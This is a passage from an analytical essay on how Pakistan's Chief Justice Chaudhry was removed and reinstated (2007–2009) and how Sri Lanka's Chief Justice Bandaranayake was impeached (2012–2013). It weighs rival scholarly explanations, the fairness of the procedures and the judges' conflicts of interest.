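On 6 November eight judges, some of them just appointed, declared the seven-judge order illegal. Ten judges under Dogar dismissed Wajihuddin's petition, which cleared the way for Musharraf's second term. On 23 November seven judges upheld the emergency in a case brought by Tikka Iqbal Muhammad Khan. They relied on the maxim *salus populi suprema lex* (the welfare of the people is the highest law) and, according to Chaudhry's court, granted relief that the petitioner had not requested. The following February thirteen judges dismissed an application to review that decision, though it had been filed after the deadline. Chaudhry's court suspected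 that thirteen judges sat because twelve had decided the leading case on Musharraf's earlier coup, and a larger bench would appear to outrank them.

These descriptions come from the judges Dogar's court had displaced, who were bound to be harsh. But within three weeks of the oath, Musharraf had what he had failed to get from Chaudhry's court in three months. He left the army on 28 November, according to a column in the Daily Times. He ended the emergency in mid-December, but the deposed judges remained out of office.

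### Strikes, motorcades and Karachi

Musharraf now controlled the courts but not the lawyers, who had been organising since March.

They had not admired Chaudhry at first. On the night of 9 March, Malik doubted whether anyone would strike for a judge whom many senior lawyers disliked, and feared looking like a fool if he asked. He telephoned the presidents of more than a hundred bar associations over ten hours and found that they backed him. At five in the morning he reached Chaudhry and told him not to resign. The Pakistan Bar Council, which regulates the profession, called a national strike a few hours later.

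Most of the leaders Maryam Khan interviewed said what angered them was the way the chief justice was removed, by being summoned before generals and told to go. The government had helped spread this impression by releasing pictures of the meeting, which television showed repeatedly. Newspapers then printed a photograph of police pulling Chaudhry into a car by his hair on the morning of his first hearing before the council.

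Aitzaz Ahsan, Chaudhry's lead counsel and a veteran politician of the Pakistan People's Party (PPP), had taken the case on condition that Chaudhry made no political statements against Musharraf, warning him that the other judges would otherwise abandon him. Chaudhry instead toured the country's bar associations, giving lectures on the rule of law. In early May Ahsan drove him from Islamabad to Lahore. The trip normally took four hours, but crowds along the road stretched it to more than twenty, and television carried it live. Ahsan believed the judges hearing the case softened only after that journey. He had an interest in thinking so, but the former chief justice Siddiqui also thought the campaign had helped the judges.

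The next large rally ended in a massacre. Chaudhry was due to address lawyers in Karachi on 12 May, and the Muttahida Qaumi Movement (MQM), a party allied with Musharraf, organised a rival demonstration there. Berkman writes that Musharraf refused to provide extra security despite threats of violence, and that armed groups killed thirty-four people. Other counts are above forty. MQM and opposition supporters fought gun battles, and each side blamed the other. Gunmen also attacked the offices of a television station. Chaudhry's tour continued after the killings, and journalists became more sympathetic to him.

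The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict estimates that roughly 80,000 lawyers joined the campaign. Doctors, engineers, traders, trade unionists, students and religious scholars marched with them. Islamist parties were among the earliest supporters. One protest group in Islamabad began when the activist Ghazala Minallah wrote a letter to a newspaper. She and a dentist who had read it texted their contacts, asking them to meet outside the Supreme Court.

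### A second government with a reason to wait

After the emergency the lawyers had no sympathetic court to argue in, so they refused to appear in the courts that Dogar's allies now ran. The boycott was total at first, but it hurt litigants and lawyers who lived on daily fees, and the bar reduced it to one day a week plus a one-hour strike on the other days. Bar leaders also boycotted the general election of February 2008, and Ahsan withdrew his candidacy.

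The PPP won the most seats. Its leader, Benazir Bhutto, had been assassinated in December, and her widower, Asif Ali Zardari, now ran the party. The party formed a government with the runner-up, former prime minister Nawaz Sharif's Pakistan Muslim League (N). The new government freed the judges in March, and Zardari and Sharif promised to restore them by the end of April.

April passed without the judges being reinstated. Zardari had benefited from the National Reconciliation Ordinance, an amnesty of October 2007 in which Musharraf dropped corruption charges against Bhutto, Zardari and others as part of a political bargain. Chaudhry's court had blocked the ordinance before the emergency, and Berkman suggests that Zardari feared Chaudhry would strike it down. That fear was reasonable, since the restored court did so in December 2009. The elected government had condemned the removals, but it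 now benefited from the judges' absence.

In June 2008 lawyers, deposed judges and party workers drove across the country to Islamabad in what they called a long march. Many expected to sit outside the Supreme Court until the government gave in. Ahsan announced that there would be no sit-in, and people went home. Younger lawyers were furious with him, and people still dispute his reasons.

Two months later Musharraf resigned to avoid impeachment, and Zardari became president. The government had been offering to reinstate the deposed judges if they took a fresh oath. The judges had refused in the spring, but many now accepted, even though the lawyers who had gone to jail for them pleaded with them not to. By the end of the year only eleven were still off the bench, including Chaudhry, and most of those had received no offer.

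Zardari used the fresh oath to choose which judges came back, much as Musharraf had used an oath to choose which ones left. The offers let him restore nearly everyone while leaving out the judge he had most reason to fear. The oath also suited him because a judge who took it returned as a new appointee, which implied that the removal of November 2007 had been valid.

### The march of March 2009

In February 2009 the Supreme Court, still under Dogar, upheld a ruling that barred Nawaz Sharif from public office. Zardari then put Punjab, the largest province and the base of Sharif's party, under its governor's direct rule. Sharif, who had left the coalition the previous year, now had a personal grievance against both the president and Dogar's court.

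The lawyers had planned a second long march for March, when Dogar was due to retire. Ahsan later told Berkman that he had answered Sharif's doubts about a sit-in by saying that both their careers would be finished if either backed out. Sharif joined and brought many party workers. Demonstrators set out despite a government ban on rallies. On 16 March, before they could assemble at the Supreme Court, the government announced that it would restore Chaudhry and the remaining judges.

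Berkman describes hurried negotiations in the last hours, with the government apparently close to collapse. The evidence that the army played a part in them is thin, though many Pakistanis treat the claim as settled. Maryam Khan found that lawyers commonly believed Sharif's support had been decisive, "possibly" together with a deal involving the army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani.

### Rival explanations

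The scholars who have studied the campaign disagree, partly because they're explaining different parts of it.

In *Miscarriage of Chief Justice* (2010), the legal scholar Shoaib Ghias explains why the lawyers rallied by describing a "politics of reciprocity", in which the court kept the government from penetrating the bar and the bar then protected the court. An important example is the disputed 2006 election for president of the Supreme Court Bar Association. The outgoing president, a Musharraf loyalist, declared Malik the loser. When the dispute reached Chaudhry's court, it sent the matter back to the Pakistan Bar Council, where Malik had allies. Malik won.

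Maryam Khan asked Malik and Ahsan about an alliance, and both were astonished at the idea. Ahsan, who had argued the council's side, recalled Chaudhry attacking Malik's lawyer and trying to send the case to another court until his fellow judges began asking questions. That both men still denied an alliance eleven years later makes a deliberate bargain look unlikely. But the ruling did help put an opponent of Musharraf at the head of the association a few months before the suspension, so Ghias could be right about its effect even if he is wrong about its purpose.

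To explain why judges would risk their careers, Kureshi argues that they seek the approval of whoever controls their promotion and reputation. Under earlier military rulers, that was largely the government. In the 1990s, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents must accept the chief justice's choice of new judges, and judges tended to pick lawyers with good reputations in the profession. Bar associations also published the names of judges they considered collaborators and refused to appear before them. One former judge told Kureshi that a judge's audience "is basically first the lawyers".

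Kureshi's theory explains well why judges such as Chaudhry and Ramday took an oath in 2000 and refused one in 2007. It explains the differences between courts less well. Judges in Sindh and Balochistan had come up through the same appointment system, yet 24 of 28 lost office in Sindh and none of five did in Balochistan. Nor does the theory easily explain 2008, when most of the deposed judges took the oath that the bar's leaders were begging them to refuse. Kureshi could reply that the bar was by then divided, so its disapproval counted for less. In any case, his theory concerns the judges' defiance in November 2007, and defiance alone had left them under house arrest.

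Berkman gives more weight to the public. He draws on law professor David Law's argument that an independent court helps citizens act together by telling them when a government has broken the rules, because they trust the court's judgment. Polls fit this fairly well. Approval of the courts rose from 51 per cent in March 2007 to 77 per cent that September, and in November 70 per cent of those surveyed opposed the emergency. A farmer on a train told Berkman that nobody was safe if Musharraf could do as he liked to the chief justice.

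That idea probably spread largely through television. Berkman also stresses videos, blogs and text messages, but internet access was below ten per cent, as *Network Effects in Democratic Reform* points out, so online video cannot have reached most Pakistanis directly. Television stations also had commercial reasons to keep going. The head of Geo TV, which stayed off the air longest, said the station lost a great deal of money but could charge more afterwards because viewers trusted it.

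But public sympathy cannot explain the timing, because it was high through most of 2008 and Zardari still did not yield. Berkman concedes that the protests recovered only when Zardari turned against Sharif. Maryam Khan concludes that the judges would very likely not have returned without party support. She also thinks solidarity among lawyers had largely broken down by then. A PPP loyalist had become chairman of the Pakistan Bar Council, and Ahsan and another leader, Hamid Khan, were backing rival candidates in a bar election.

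Party backing does not fully explain the reinstatement either, because party workers had marched in large numbers in June 2008 and achieved nothing. In March 2009 Sharif was fighting for his own right to hold office and for his party's control of Punjab, and this time the marchers planned to stay. His commitment to judicial independence was not deep. In 1997, when he was prime minister and faced a contempt case, his supporters had stormed the Supreme Court building. But in 2009 he could not easily settle for less than reinstatement, at least until his own problem was solved, and this made him a useful ally for the lawyers.

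The army had reasons both to oppose Chaudhry's return and to accept it. He had pursued its intelligence agencies over the missing persons, so generals had reason to prefer him gone. But the dispute over Musharraf's two offices no longer mattered after he gave up his command, and a siege of the capital might have forced soldiers to defend an unpopular president against a crowd with public support. If Kayani did press Zardari to yield, he was probably more worried about disorder than about Chaudhry. Or Zardari may have given way simply because he could not be sure the army would defend him.

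The lawyers seem to deserve most of the credit for keeping attention on the issue for two years, and Sharif for the final pressure that led to reinstatement. Neither kind of support could be relied on in another country, or even in Pakistan a second time.

### The judgment of 31 July 2009

Four months after his return, Chaudhry presided over the fourteen-judge bench that decided whether the emergency had been lawful. The Sindh High Court Bar Association and the lawyer Nadeem Ahmed had brought the petitions. The court sent a notice to Musharraf's house, but a man there refused to accept it, and nobody appeared in court for Musharraf.

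The judges declared the emergency, the Provisional Constitutional Order and the oath decree unconstitutional. They also held that the Dogar court's rulings upholding these measures were void. By their reasoning, the deposed judges had never left office, and Dogar had never been chief justice because the post had never been vacant.

The court immediately removed the judges appointed on Dogar's advice, more than a hundred by Berkman's count. It reasoned that Dogar had not been chief justice and so could not give the advice the constitution required. Appointees who had come from a lower court went back to it. Other judges had already been in office before 3 November and had taken the oath despite the seven-judge order. The court could not treat them as if they had never been appointed, so it told the government to send their cases to the Supreme Judicial Council for misconduct. It exempted High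 Court judges who had since received new posts with Chaudhry's approval.

As in 2007, the court protected the ordinary work of people whose appointments it had cancelled, including judgments by the removed judges and oaths sworn before Dogar. The judges said their ruling did not affect the 2008 election or the government it produced, including President Zardari. But they abolished the Islamabad High Court, which Musharraf had created by decree, and held that a finance law could not enlarge the Supreme Court from 17 judges to 30. They also added a clause to the judges' code of conduct making it misconduct to support anyone who takes power unconstitutionally.

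That clause applied only to future conduct, which benefited judges who had taken the oath in 2000. The misconduct cases likewise rested on disobedience to the order of November 2007, and no such order existed in 2000. The distinction is valid, since judges in 2007 had clear notice of what the law required. But it meant that Chaudhry, who had himself taken a military ruler's oath and later become chief justice, was sending colleagues for discipline for doing something very similar.

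A more serious objection is that Chaudhry should not have sat on the case at all. In its own petition, the bar association attacked Dogar for presiding over the case that confirmed him in office, because nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Chaudhry did the same when he ruled that he had been chief justice all along and that the seven-judge order he had led was binding. Hamid Khan and Rashid Razvi, two leaders of the campaign to restore him, argued for the bar association. The attorney general, Latif Khosa, had also once taken part in the campaign. Dawn's text lists nobody as appearing for the judges who were about to lose their seats.

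Chaudhry also stood to gain from the result, which emptied more than a hundred judicial posts. Under the rule Kureshi describes, the president would have to follow the chief justice's recommendations in filling them. Courting the Law's *How the Lawyers' Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict* notes that commentators came to speak of "Chaudhry's Court", identifying the court with him.

The court can be excused for hearing the case because no neutral bench existed. Almost every senior judge had either lost office in November 2007 or gained or kept it by taking the oath, and the legal case against the emergency was strong enough that another bench would probably have reached the same result. But these reasons do not excuse Chaudhry for presiding. Thirteen judges had decided his suspension without him in July 2007, and the thirteen other judges on the July 2009 bench could have decided this case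 without him too.

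## Sri Lanka, 2011 to January 2013: the impeachment of Shirani Bandaranayake

Sri Lanka's president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, could remove Chief Justice Shirani Bandaranayake through a procedure in the constitution, whereas Pervez Musharraf had to suspend Pakistan's constitution to remove Chaudhry in November 2007. Rajapaksa could use the procedure because his coalition, the United People's Freedom Alliance, held about two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Its members brought charges against Bandaranayake on 1 November 2012 and voted to remove her ten weeks later. Before the vote, the country's two highest courts ruled that the committee that had found her guilty had no legal power to do so.

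### A judge the government had trusted

Bandaranayake joined the Supreme Court in 1996 from the University of Colombo, where she had been dean of law. She was the first woman and the first academic on the court. Robertson describes her judgments as conventional and rather conservative. When Rajapaksa promoted her to chief justice in May 2011, some human rights groups objected because they saw her as his ally.

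Their main reason was a 2010 case about the 18th Amendment to the constitution. The amendment let a president serve more than two terms. It also replaced the Constitutional Council, whose approval the president had needed to appoint senior judges and other top officials, with a council of politicians who could only offer observations. The cabinet had certified the bill as urgent, so five judges led by Bandaranayake heard the objections in a single day.

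The objectors argued that changes this large needed a referendum. The Supreme Court of Sri Lanka (2010) disagreed. It reasoned that dropping the term limit would widen the voters' choice, since they could now re-elect a president who had already won twice. It described the new council as only a way of "redefining the restrictions" on the president's power to appoint. That description had some basis in practice, because the old council had stopped working in 2005 and the president had chosen judges alone since then. But the amendment turned that lapse into the constitutional rule. Bandaranayake had helped approve the system under which Rajapaksa would appoint her chief justice the next year and choose her replacement in 2013. That replacement was Mohan Peiris, who had defended the amendment before her as attorney general.

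Shortly before her promotion, Rajapaksa had also made her husband, Pradeep Kariyawasam, chairman of the National Savings Bank. Some commentators worried that she would rule in his favour in return. Kariyawasam resigned in May 2012, after the bank lost public money on a share purchase. The government could then use his appointment to put pressure on her.

### Two bills and the provincial councils

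The rulings that ended this good relationship concerned Sri Lanka's nine provincial councils, which have constitutional powers over land and development. Before parliament takes up a bill on a subject within the councils' powers, the government must ask every council for its views on the bill. The Supreme Court cannot strike down a law that parliament has passed, but citizens have a week to challenge a bill after it appears on parliament's agenda.

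The Town and Country Planning (Amendment) Bill would have let the government declare land in urban areas "protected" or "sacred" and then acquire it. In December 2011 a panel under Bandaranayake held that the bill had to go to the provincial councils before Parliament could pass it. A lawyer had made a similar argument against the 18th Amendment in 2010, but the amendment passed. The councils raised concerns about the planning bill, two parties in the governing coalition opposed it, and the government dropped it.

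The Divineguma Bill, which the government introduced in August 2012, mattered more. It would merge three development and welfare agencies into one department under Basil Rajapaksa, the minister of economic development and a brother of the president. According to International Crisis Group's *Impeachment of the Sri Lankan Chief Justice* (2013), this would bring programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars under his ministry. The International Bar Association's report, *A Crisis of Legitimacy*, gives a much larger figure, which its investigators heard from people they do not name. It says the bill would have allowed the transfer of 480 billion rupees, about £2.5 billion, into a fund exempt from ordinary parliamentary oversight.

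In September the court ruled that this bill, too, had to go to the councils. The coalition controlled eight of them, and all eight approved it within weeks. The ninth, in the largely Tamil Northern Province, had no elected members, so the province's governor, a presidential appointee, approved it instead. On 31 October another panel under Bandaranayake held that a governor could not stand in for an elected council. Parliament would therefore need a two-thirds majority to pass the bill, and one clause would also need a referendum.

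The two Divineguma rulings did fairly little to obstruct the government's bill. The first delayed it by about three weeks. After the second, the government amended the bill to avoid a referendum, and parliament passed it on 8 January 2013 with the two-thirds majority the coalition already had. Three days later the coalition voted to remove the chief justice. By then it no longer needed her gone to pass the bill, but the government would face the same obstacle whenever it wanted to take powers from the provinces, and if she stayed, she would choose the judges who heard the challenge. Two other judges had joined her in each ruling, and the coalition charged neither of them.

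### Pressure before the charges

On 13 September, shortly before the first Divineguma ruling, the president's secretary telephoned to say that Rajapaksa wanted to see the three members of the Judicial Service Commission, which Bandaranayake chaired. The secretary gave no reason, and the judges declined. Robertson notes that two of them were sitting on the Divineguma case and has no doubt that they feared a meeting would compromise them. Rajapaksa later said he had wanted to discuss their budget in his role as finance minister. That is possible, but his secretary could easily have said so at the time.

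The commission's secretary, a district judge named Manjula Tillekaratne, complained publicly of threats and intimidation. *A Crisis of Legitimacy* calls this the commission's first public complaint of interference. On 4 October the president told senior editors that Tillekaratne was under investigation for sexually harassing a magistrate, though the alleged victim denied that it had happened. Three days later four armed men attacked Tillekaratne in his car in Colombo and put him in hospital. Lower-court judges stopped work for a day in protest. Nobody has shown that the government ordered the attack, but the police had arrested no one when Robertson wrote his report the following year.

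Meanwhile the Bribery Commission, whose members the president appointed, was investigating Bandaranayake's husband. It questioned him in August, around the time of the first Divineguma hearing, and charged him on 25 October, six days before the second ruling. The bank's loss was real and deserved investigation, but commentators asked why the commission had summoned only him when others had been more closely involved in the purchase.

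The speed of the impeachment motion suggests that someone had prepared it in advance. It contained fourteen charges, and 117 coalition members had signed it by the day after the second ruling. Newspapers had reported since late September that ministers were discussing "strong measures" against the judges, so the drafting may have begun after the first ruling. Some signatories may not have read the motion. According to Jayawickrama's *The Removal from Office of the Chief Justice of Sri Lanka* (2013), the one coalition member who refused to sign said he had received a blank sheet with no charges on it.

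A few days after the motion, Arundika Fernando, a member of parliament from the coalition, told a public meeting that the government wanted "to be rid of her" because of her influence on Divineguma. This came close to admitting that the motion was a punishment, although Fernando could not speak for the president. The remark is consistent with the motion's timing and with what several witnesses told the International Bar Association's investigators, who had no doubt that the rulings had influenced the decision.

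### Standing Order 78A

For six years after the constitution came into force in 1978, parliament set up no procedure for investigating a judge under Article 107. In 1984, President J.R. Jayewardene wanted to discipline Chief Justice Neville Samarakoon for the speech that criticised his government. Samarakoon was only months from retirement, and Jayawickrama, a former permanent secretary of the justice ministry, explains that legislation would have taken too long. Parliament instead added Standing Order 78A to its own rules of procedure, drafting and adopting it overnight.

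Samarakoon's lawyers argued throughout the committee's fourteen meetings that it was unconstitutional. The three opposition members similarly argued that a committee of politicians could not treat misbehaviour as "proved" unless a judicial body had proved it. One of the three had become a cabinet minister and the government's chief whip by the time of Bandaranayake's impeachment. Samarakoon reached retirement age before the committee finished, and it then cleared him. According to Jayawickrama, the party that used the order in 2012 had voted against it in 1984.

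Under the order, the speaker picks a select committee of at least seven members of parliament. The committee sends the judge the allegations and sets a deadline for a written defence. The judge may appear with a lawyer and offer evidence "in disproof" of the charges. The committee must report within a month of its first sitting unless parliament grants more time. Its proceedings stay secret unless it finds the judge guilty. Parliament must then wait another month before it votes.

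The order lacks most of the protections that make a trial fair. It does not specify who must prove the charges or how strong the proof must be, and the word "disproof" suggests that the judge must prove innocence. It does not give the judge a right to see the evidence in good time or to question hostile witnesses. It also allows the speaker to fill the committee with ministers, including any who have a grudge against the judge.

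A law would have been a sounder basis for such a committee than standing orders, partly because the constitution reserves judicial power for courts and other bodies created by the constitution or by law. Standing orders are not law under the constitution's definition. Parliament can exercise judicial power directly only over its own privileges, and Jayawickrama points out that even there it could do no more to outsiders than reprimand them or remove them from the premises. If parliament had put the procedure in a bill, citizens could also have challenged it in the Supreme Court before it passed, as they did with Divineguma. In 2000 the parties agreed on a draft constitutional amendment that would have given these inquiries to a judicial tribunal, but they dropped it for unrelated reasons.

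### Fourteen charges, five examined

The select committee examined the first five charges and upheld three of them.

| Charge | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bought a flat for relatives from a company involved in a Supreme Court case, then took over the case | Upheld |
| 2 and 3 | Included a failure to declare money connected with that purchase | Not upheld |
| 4 | Left more than twenty bank accounts out of her declarations of assets | Upheld |
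| 5 | Stayed in office while her husband faced a corruption case in a court she supervised | Upheld |
| 7, 8 and 10 | Misapplied the rules on petitions in the Divineguma case and was biased towards a petitioner | Not examined |
| 6, 9 and 11–14 | Mostly misused her position on the Judicial Service Commission | Not examined |

The motive for the impeachment is clearest in the unexamined charges. A citizen who challenges a bill must deliver a copy of the petition to the speaker at the same time as filing it in court. In the first Divineguma case, one petitioner had posted the copy on the last permitted day, and it arrived three days later. Another had addressed it to parliament's secretary general. The government's lawyer asked the court to dismiss both petitions. The judges looked up "delivery" in the Oxford English Dictionary and refused. Charges 7 and 8 accused Bandaranayake of misbehaviour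 for that decision. Charge 10 alleged bias because one petitioner, the Centre for Policy Alternatives, had published an academic article of hers about twenty years earlier.

The two charges about petitions do not mention Divineguma by name, but they made a ruling the ground for removal, so for these charges there is no need to infer retaliation from timing. The committee left them aside, which allowed it to base its verdict on Bandaranayake's private affairs.

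The first charge was the most serious of the three the committee upheld. The Supreme Court was handling the collapse of a group of companies in which about 9,000 depositors had lost money. One of the companies, Trillium, owned a housing development in Colombo. Bandaranayake's sister and brother-in-law, who lived in Australia, bought a flat there, and she paid for it with their money under a power of attorney. In mid-2011 she replaced Justice Shiranee Tilakawardane on the companies' case and presided over it herself. The committee concluded that she had a financial interest in the case and must have had an "ulterior motive" for taking it.

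Robertson found no ruling by Bandaranayake that benefited her sister, only what seem to have been routine hearings. Bandaranayake had openly declared that she was holding money for the flat. According to an affidavit she filed after the verdict, she moved the case because other judges refused to sit with Tilakawardane. Tilakawardane had told the committee that colleagues were objecting to her. The committee also cited a discount on the flat, although there was evidence that the company gave it to every buyer.

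This falls well short of proving that she took the case to help her sister. But Robertson seems to take the conflict of interest too lightly. A judge who has personally paid a company for a relative's flat should normally leave that company's case to colleagues. The committee could easily have checked whether she had a good reason for replacing Tilakawardane by asking the other judges, but it called none of them.

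The fourth charge shrank once the committee obtained records from the banks. Robertson counted thirteen accounts in the evidence. Some were internal accounts the banks had created, some Bandaranayake had declared elsewhere on the form, and others were empty. The committee decided that she had to declare even empty accounts. That reading of the law on asset declarations may or may not be right, but breaking that law is a crime, and nobody had prosecuted her for it. The committee also held it against her that some bank records gave her title as chief justice.

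The fifth charge concerned her husband's prosecution and alleged no wrongdoing by her. Because she chaired the commission that disciplined magistrates, the committee doubted that a magistrate could try her husband impartially. The worry was reasonable, but the usual solution was for her to take no part in any decision affecting his case or the magistrate hearing it. Removing her treated her husband's prosecution, which a commission of presidential appointees had begun, as her own misbehaviour.

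### From the first sitting to the verdict

The speaker, Chamal Rajapaksa, was another of the president's brothers. On 14 November he appointed eleven members to the select committee. Seven belonged to the government (six cabinet ministers and a deputy minister) and four to the opposition. According to Robertson, all seven government members had signed the charges they were about to try.

Much of what the public knows about the hearing comes from parliament's 1,575-page record. The International Bar Association's investigators relied heavily on it because the government had revoked their visas. They also interviewed almost twenty people in Sri Lanka by telephone and internet. The government ignored their requests for interviews, so their report contains little of the ministers' account, but parliament's record includes the main dates and decisions.

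The committee gave Bandaranayake eight days to answer all fourteen charges in writing, and later extended the deadline to 30 November. It refused her lawyers' request for six more weeks. She asked two ministers to step down from the committee because she had ruled against one of them in 2010 and against the other's wife in 2012, but both stayed. She offered to give up her right to privacy so that observers could attend, but the committee refused. When her lawyers and the opposition members asked what standard of proof would apply, a government member replied that "there are no set standards" and that the committee would decide.

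On 6 December the committee gave her lawyers 989 pages of documents and said it would start investigating the charges at half past one the next afternoon. When her senior lawyer, Romesh de Silva, objected, government members shouted at him and called her a "mad woman". She and her lawyers walked out. The four opposition members withdrew the next day, complaining that the others had already made up their minds.

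The seven remaining members then heard sixteen witnesses. The International Crisis Group and Robertson both write that the committee had told Bandaranayake it would call none. *A Crisis of Legitimacy* reports only that she had no indication of which witnesses, if any, would appear. She can fairly be said to have given up her chance to question them by leaving, but the committee could have told her that witnesses were coming after all and invited her back, and it did neither.

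Tilakawardane, the court's next most senior judge, testified first, late in the afternoon. She told the committee that she had not wanted to be taken off the companies' case and did not know why she had been. The sitting reportedly ended at 8.50 that evening. If testimony began at four, each witness had about eighteen minutes on average. At 8.30 the next morning the members met again, heard an outline of their decision and learned that a 35-page draft report was ready.

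The members said they left nine charges unexamined for lack of time. The standing order gave them only a month, but they still had several days left, and the coalition had the votes to grant an extension. They could have produced the report in under twelve hours by working through the night, but the speed raises the possibility that part of it was written before they heard the witnesses.

### Two courts against parliament

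Several people had meanwhile asked the Court of Appeal for writs, court orders that quash an official decision or forbid an official act. They argued that a committee set up under a standing order could not try a judge. This raised a constitutional question, so the Court of Appeal referred it to the Supreme Court, which on 22 November asked the committee to wait for its answer. The speaker replied that the request had no effect, and the committee's chairman said, "we will ignore it".

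On 1 January 2013, three Supreme Court judges ruled that parliament had to pass an Act setting out who would try a judge, who had to prove the charges and to what standard, and how the judge could answer them. They reasoned that once a committee found a judge guilty, it was "inevitable" that parliament would ask the president to remove the judge, so the verdict in effect decided the judge's right to the office. A body can decide a person's rights only if the law gives it that power, and a standing order is not law. Standing orders could still govern how parliament debated and voted on the removal.

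Bandaranayake had filed her own application in the Court of Appeal on 19 December. The speaker and the seven ministers ignored the court's summons, but two of the opposition members appeared and accepted its authority. The attorney general, whom the judges had invited to assist them, argued that the court had no power to hear the case. The judges replied that Article 107, unlike several other articles of the constitution, does not expressly exclude the courts. On 7 January they applied the Supreme Court's ruling and quashed the committee's report.

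The Court of Appeal quashed the report but refused to issue a second writ forbidding further steps, according to the Supreme Court of Sri Lanka (2014), which later reversed the order. The Court of Appeal had even said that quashing the report did not prevent parliament from proceeding with the motion, since the 117 members who signed it were not parties to the case. Parliament therefore did not disobey a direct order when it voted. But the constitution allows removal only for "proved" misbehaviour, and with the report quashed, the only finding of misbehaviour against Bandaranayake had no legal force.

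Parliament debated the motion on 10 and 11 January and passed it by 155 votes to 49, with 20 abstentions. The motion needed 113 votes. All 155 votes in favour came from the coalition, and four coalition members abstained. During the debate, government members shouted that the Supreme Court could "go to hell".

The next day, according to Robertson, the president called the ten other Supreme Court judges to his office for an hour and a half. He appears to have asked them to tell Bandaranayake that she could keep her full pension if she resigned quietly. She did not resign. Sources differ on when the president signed the order removing her. The Supreme Court's 2014 judgment gives the date as "on or about" 12 January, while the International Crisis Group and the International Bar Association give 13 January, the day Robertson says she received it.

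### The government's case

Robertson condemned the impeachment but thought the government's objection to the courts' intervention "at least arguable". The wording of Article 107 is the best support for that objection. The article requires parliament to provide "by law or by Standing Orders" for all matters relating to the removal, including the "investigation and proof" of misbehaviour. On a plain reading, parliament could choose either method for any of these matters. The Supreme Court held that some of them needed a law, because the constitution elsewhere requires one before anyone exercises judicial power. But a court that took the word "or" at face value could have decided the other way.

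The attorney general also argued that the courts should not have the final say. The constitution gives parliament and the president the power to remove senior judges, as a check on the courts. If judges could quash an impeachment, he said, they would gain a role in removal that they had never had. They might also protect one another, and the government could remove judges who did so only through the same procedure.

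The choice of judges made this worry more concrete. A Daily FT article, *Constitutional interpretations and expeditious judicial procedure*, criticised Bandaranayake for naming the three judges who interpreted Article 107 herself, when she could have asked for five or more. All three had joined her in one of the two Divineguma rulings. Unlike Chaudhry in Pakistan in 2009, she did not sit on the case herself, and only the Supreme Court could decide a constitutional question. But the power to choose the panel gave her an influence over her own case that she should not have had. A bench of all the other judges would have been harder to criticise.

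The external affairs minister, G.L. Peiris, a former law professor and Jayawickrama's brother-in-law, also relied on foreign cases. In 1993 the United States Supreme Court refused to review the Senate's removal of Judge Walter Nixon. In 2012 the Philippine Senate removed Chief Justice Renato Corona, who, like Bandaranayake, had faced a charge of not declaring assets. These cases show that other democracies let legislators try judges. But a jury had convicted Nixon of a crime before his impeachment, and the Senate could remove him only by a two-thirds vote. Justice David Souter also wrote in Nixon's case that courts might step in if the Senate convicted someone on something like a coin toss. Corona's trial took five months, including 43 days of testimony, and was televised live.

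The government's past statements also undermined its case. In 2002 it had told the United Nations Human Rights Committee that if an inquiry under Standing Order 78A broke the rules of natural justice, "its decisions could be subject to judicial review". Opposition leaders reminded Chamal Rajapaksa that two months before the vote he had said only the Supreme Court could interpret the constitution.

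If courts had to stay out of the impeachment, as the government argued, only parliament could have given Bandaranayake a fair hearing. The coalition would still have had the votes to remove her if it had appointed committee members who had not signed the charges, set a standard of proof and given her a few weeks to read the evidence.

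## Sri Lanka after January 2013: the replacement court and the one-day return

On 15 January 2013 Bandaranayake declared that she was still the lawful chief justice, but police commandos had moved into the Supreme Court complex overnight and barricaded the gates to keep her out. *The Tale Of Two CJs*, by the journalist Dharisha Bastians, describes her successor, Mohan Peiris, arriving that day under armed guard. Peiris ran the court for two years, until a new president announced that he had never been chief justice.

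### The Peiris court

Peiris had spent his career as a lawyer, in private practice and for the state. Rajapaksa made him attorney general in 2008 and senior legal adviser to the cabinet in 2011. That year Peiris told the United Nations Committee Against Torture that a missing cartoonist, Prageeth Ekneligoda, was living abroad, a claim he could not support when a Sri Lankan court questioned him. The United Nations human rights chief, Navi Pillay, doubted that he would be impartial in cases accusing the government of serious abuses. The Bar Association boycotted his ceremonial welcome, but the other Supreme Court judges attended.

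Peiris's conduct on the bench matters more than his earlier career. In 2013 he halted a fundamental rights case against a state land corporation on the ground that courts lacked the technical competence to decide it. He advised lawyers to negotiate such problems with the government bodies concerned, according to a campaign group's statement in Sri Lanka Brief's *A radical abdication of the court's authority* (2013). People bring fundamental rights cases because they have a grievance against a government body, so sending them back to negotiate with it leaves them with very little recourse. However, one case does not establish a pattern, and judges in many countries defer to officials on technical questions.

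The clearer evidence is how Peiris handled challenges to his own appointment. The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Colombo research group, had petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that there had been no vacancy for him to fill. It named him as a respondent and asked for every judge to hear the case. On 6 February the petition came before three judges, according to Colombo Telegraph's *Mohan Pieris Tries To Select A Bench To Hear Case* (2013). One of them was Shiranee Tilakawardane, the first witness against Bandaranayake at the select committee.

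Tilakawardane should not have helped consider whether the removal had created a vacancy, because her evidence had helped to produce the verdict behind it. It is harder to say which way she would have leaned. She had a reason to defend the verdict, but she also had a possible reason to resent the new chief justice, Peiris. Rajapaksa had appointed him over her, although she had been the most senior judge after Bandaranayake.

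By July Peiris had chosen five other judges, led by Saleem Marsoof, for this case and the related ones. According to Colombo Telegraph's *CPA’s FR Challenge To Mohan Pieris’ De Facto CJ Appointment* (2013), the centre's counsel, M.A. Sumanthiran, objected that a party was picking his own judges. Marsoof replied that someone was functioning as chief justice and the judges had to obey his directions. As a compromise, Sumanthiran proposed that they ask Peiris to nominate all the judges, so that he would not be choosing among them. The government's lawyer opposed even that, and the judges did not take it up. Sumanthiran withdrew in protest.

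In Pakistan in 2007, Bhagwandas faced the same conflict of interest and named almost every judge who was free to sit. Peiris could have done the same.

One judge who had ruled for Bandaranayake also seems to have been punished for it. S. Sriskandaraja, the most senior judge of the Court of Appeal, had headed the bench that quashed the select committee's report. The government then passed him over for promotion to the Supreme Court, according to Colombo Telegraph's *CJ Shirani impeachment 5 judge SC bench throws out preliminary objections*. No judge has a right to promotion, and nobody has produced a document linking the decision to his ruling, but his colleagues could still infer a connection.

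### The judgment of 21 February 2014

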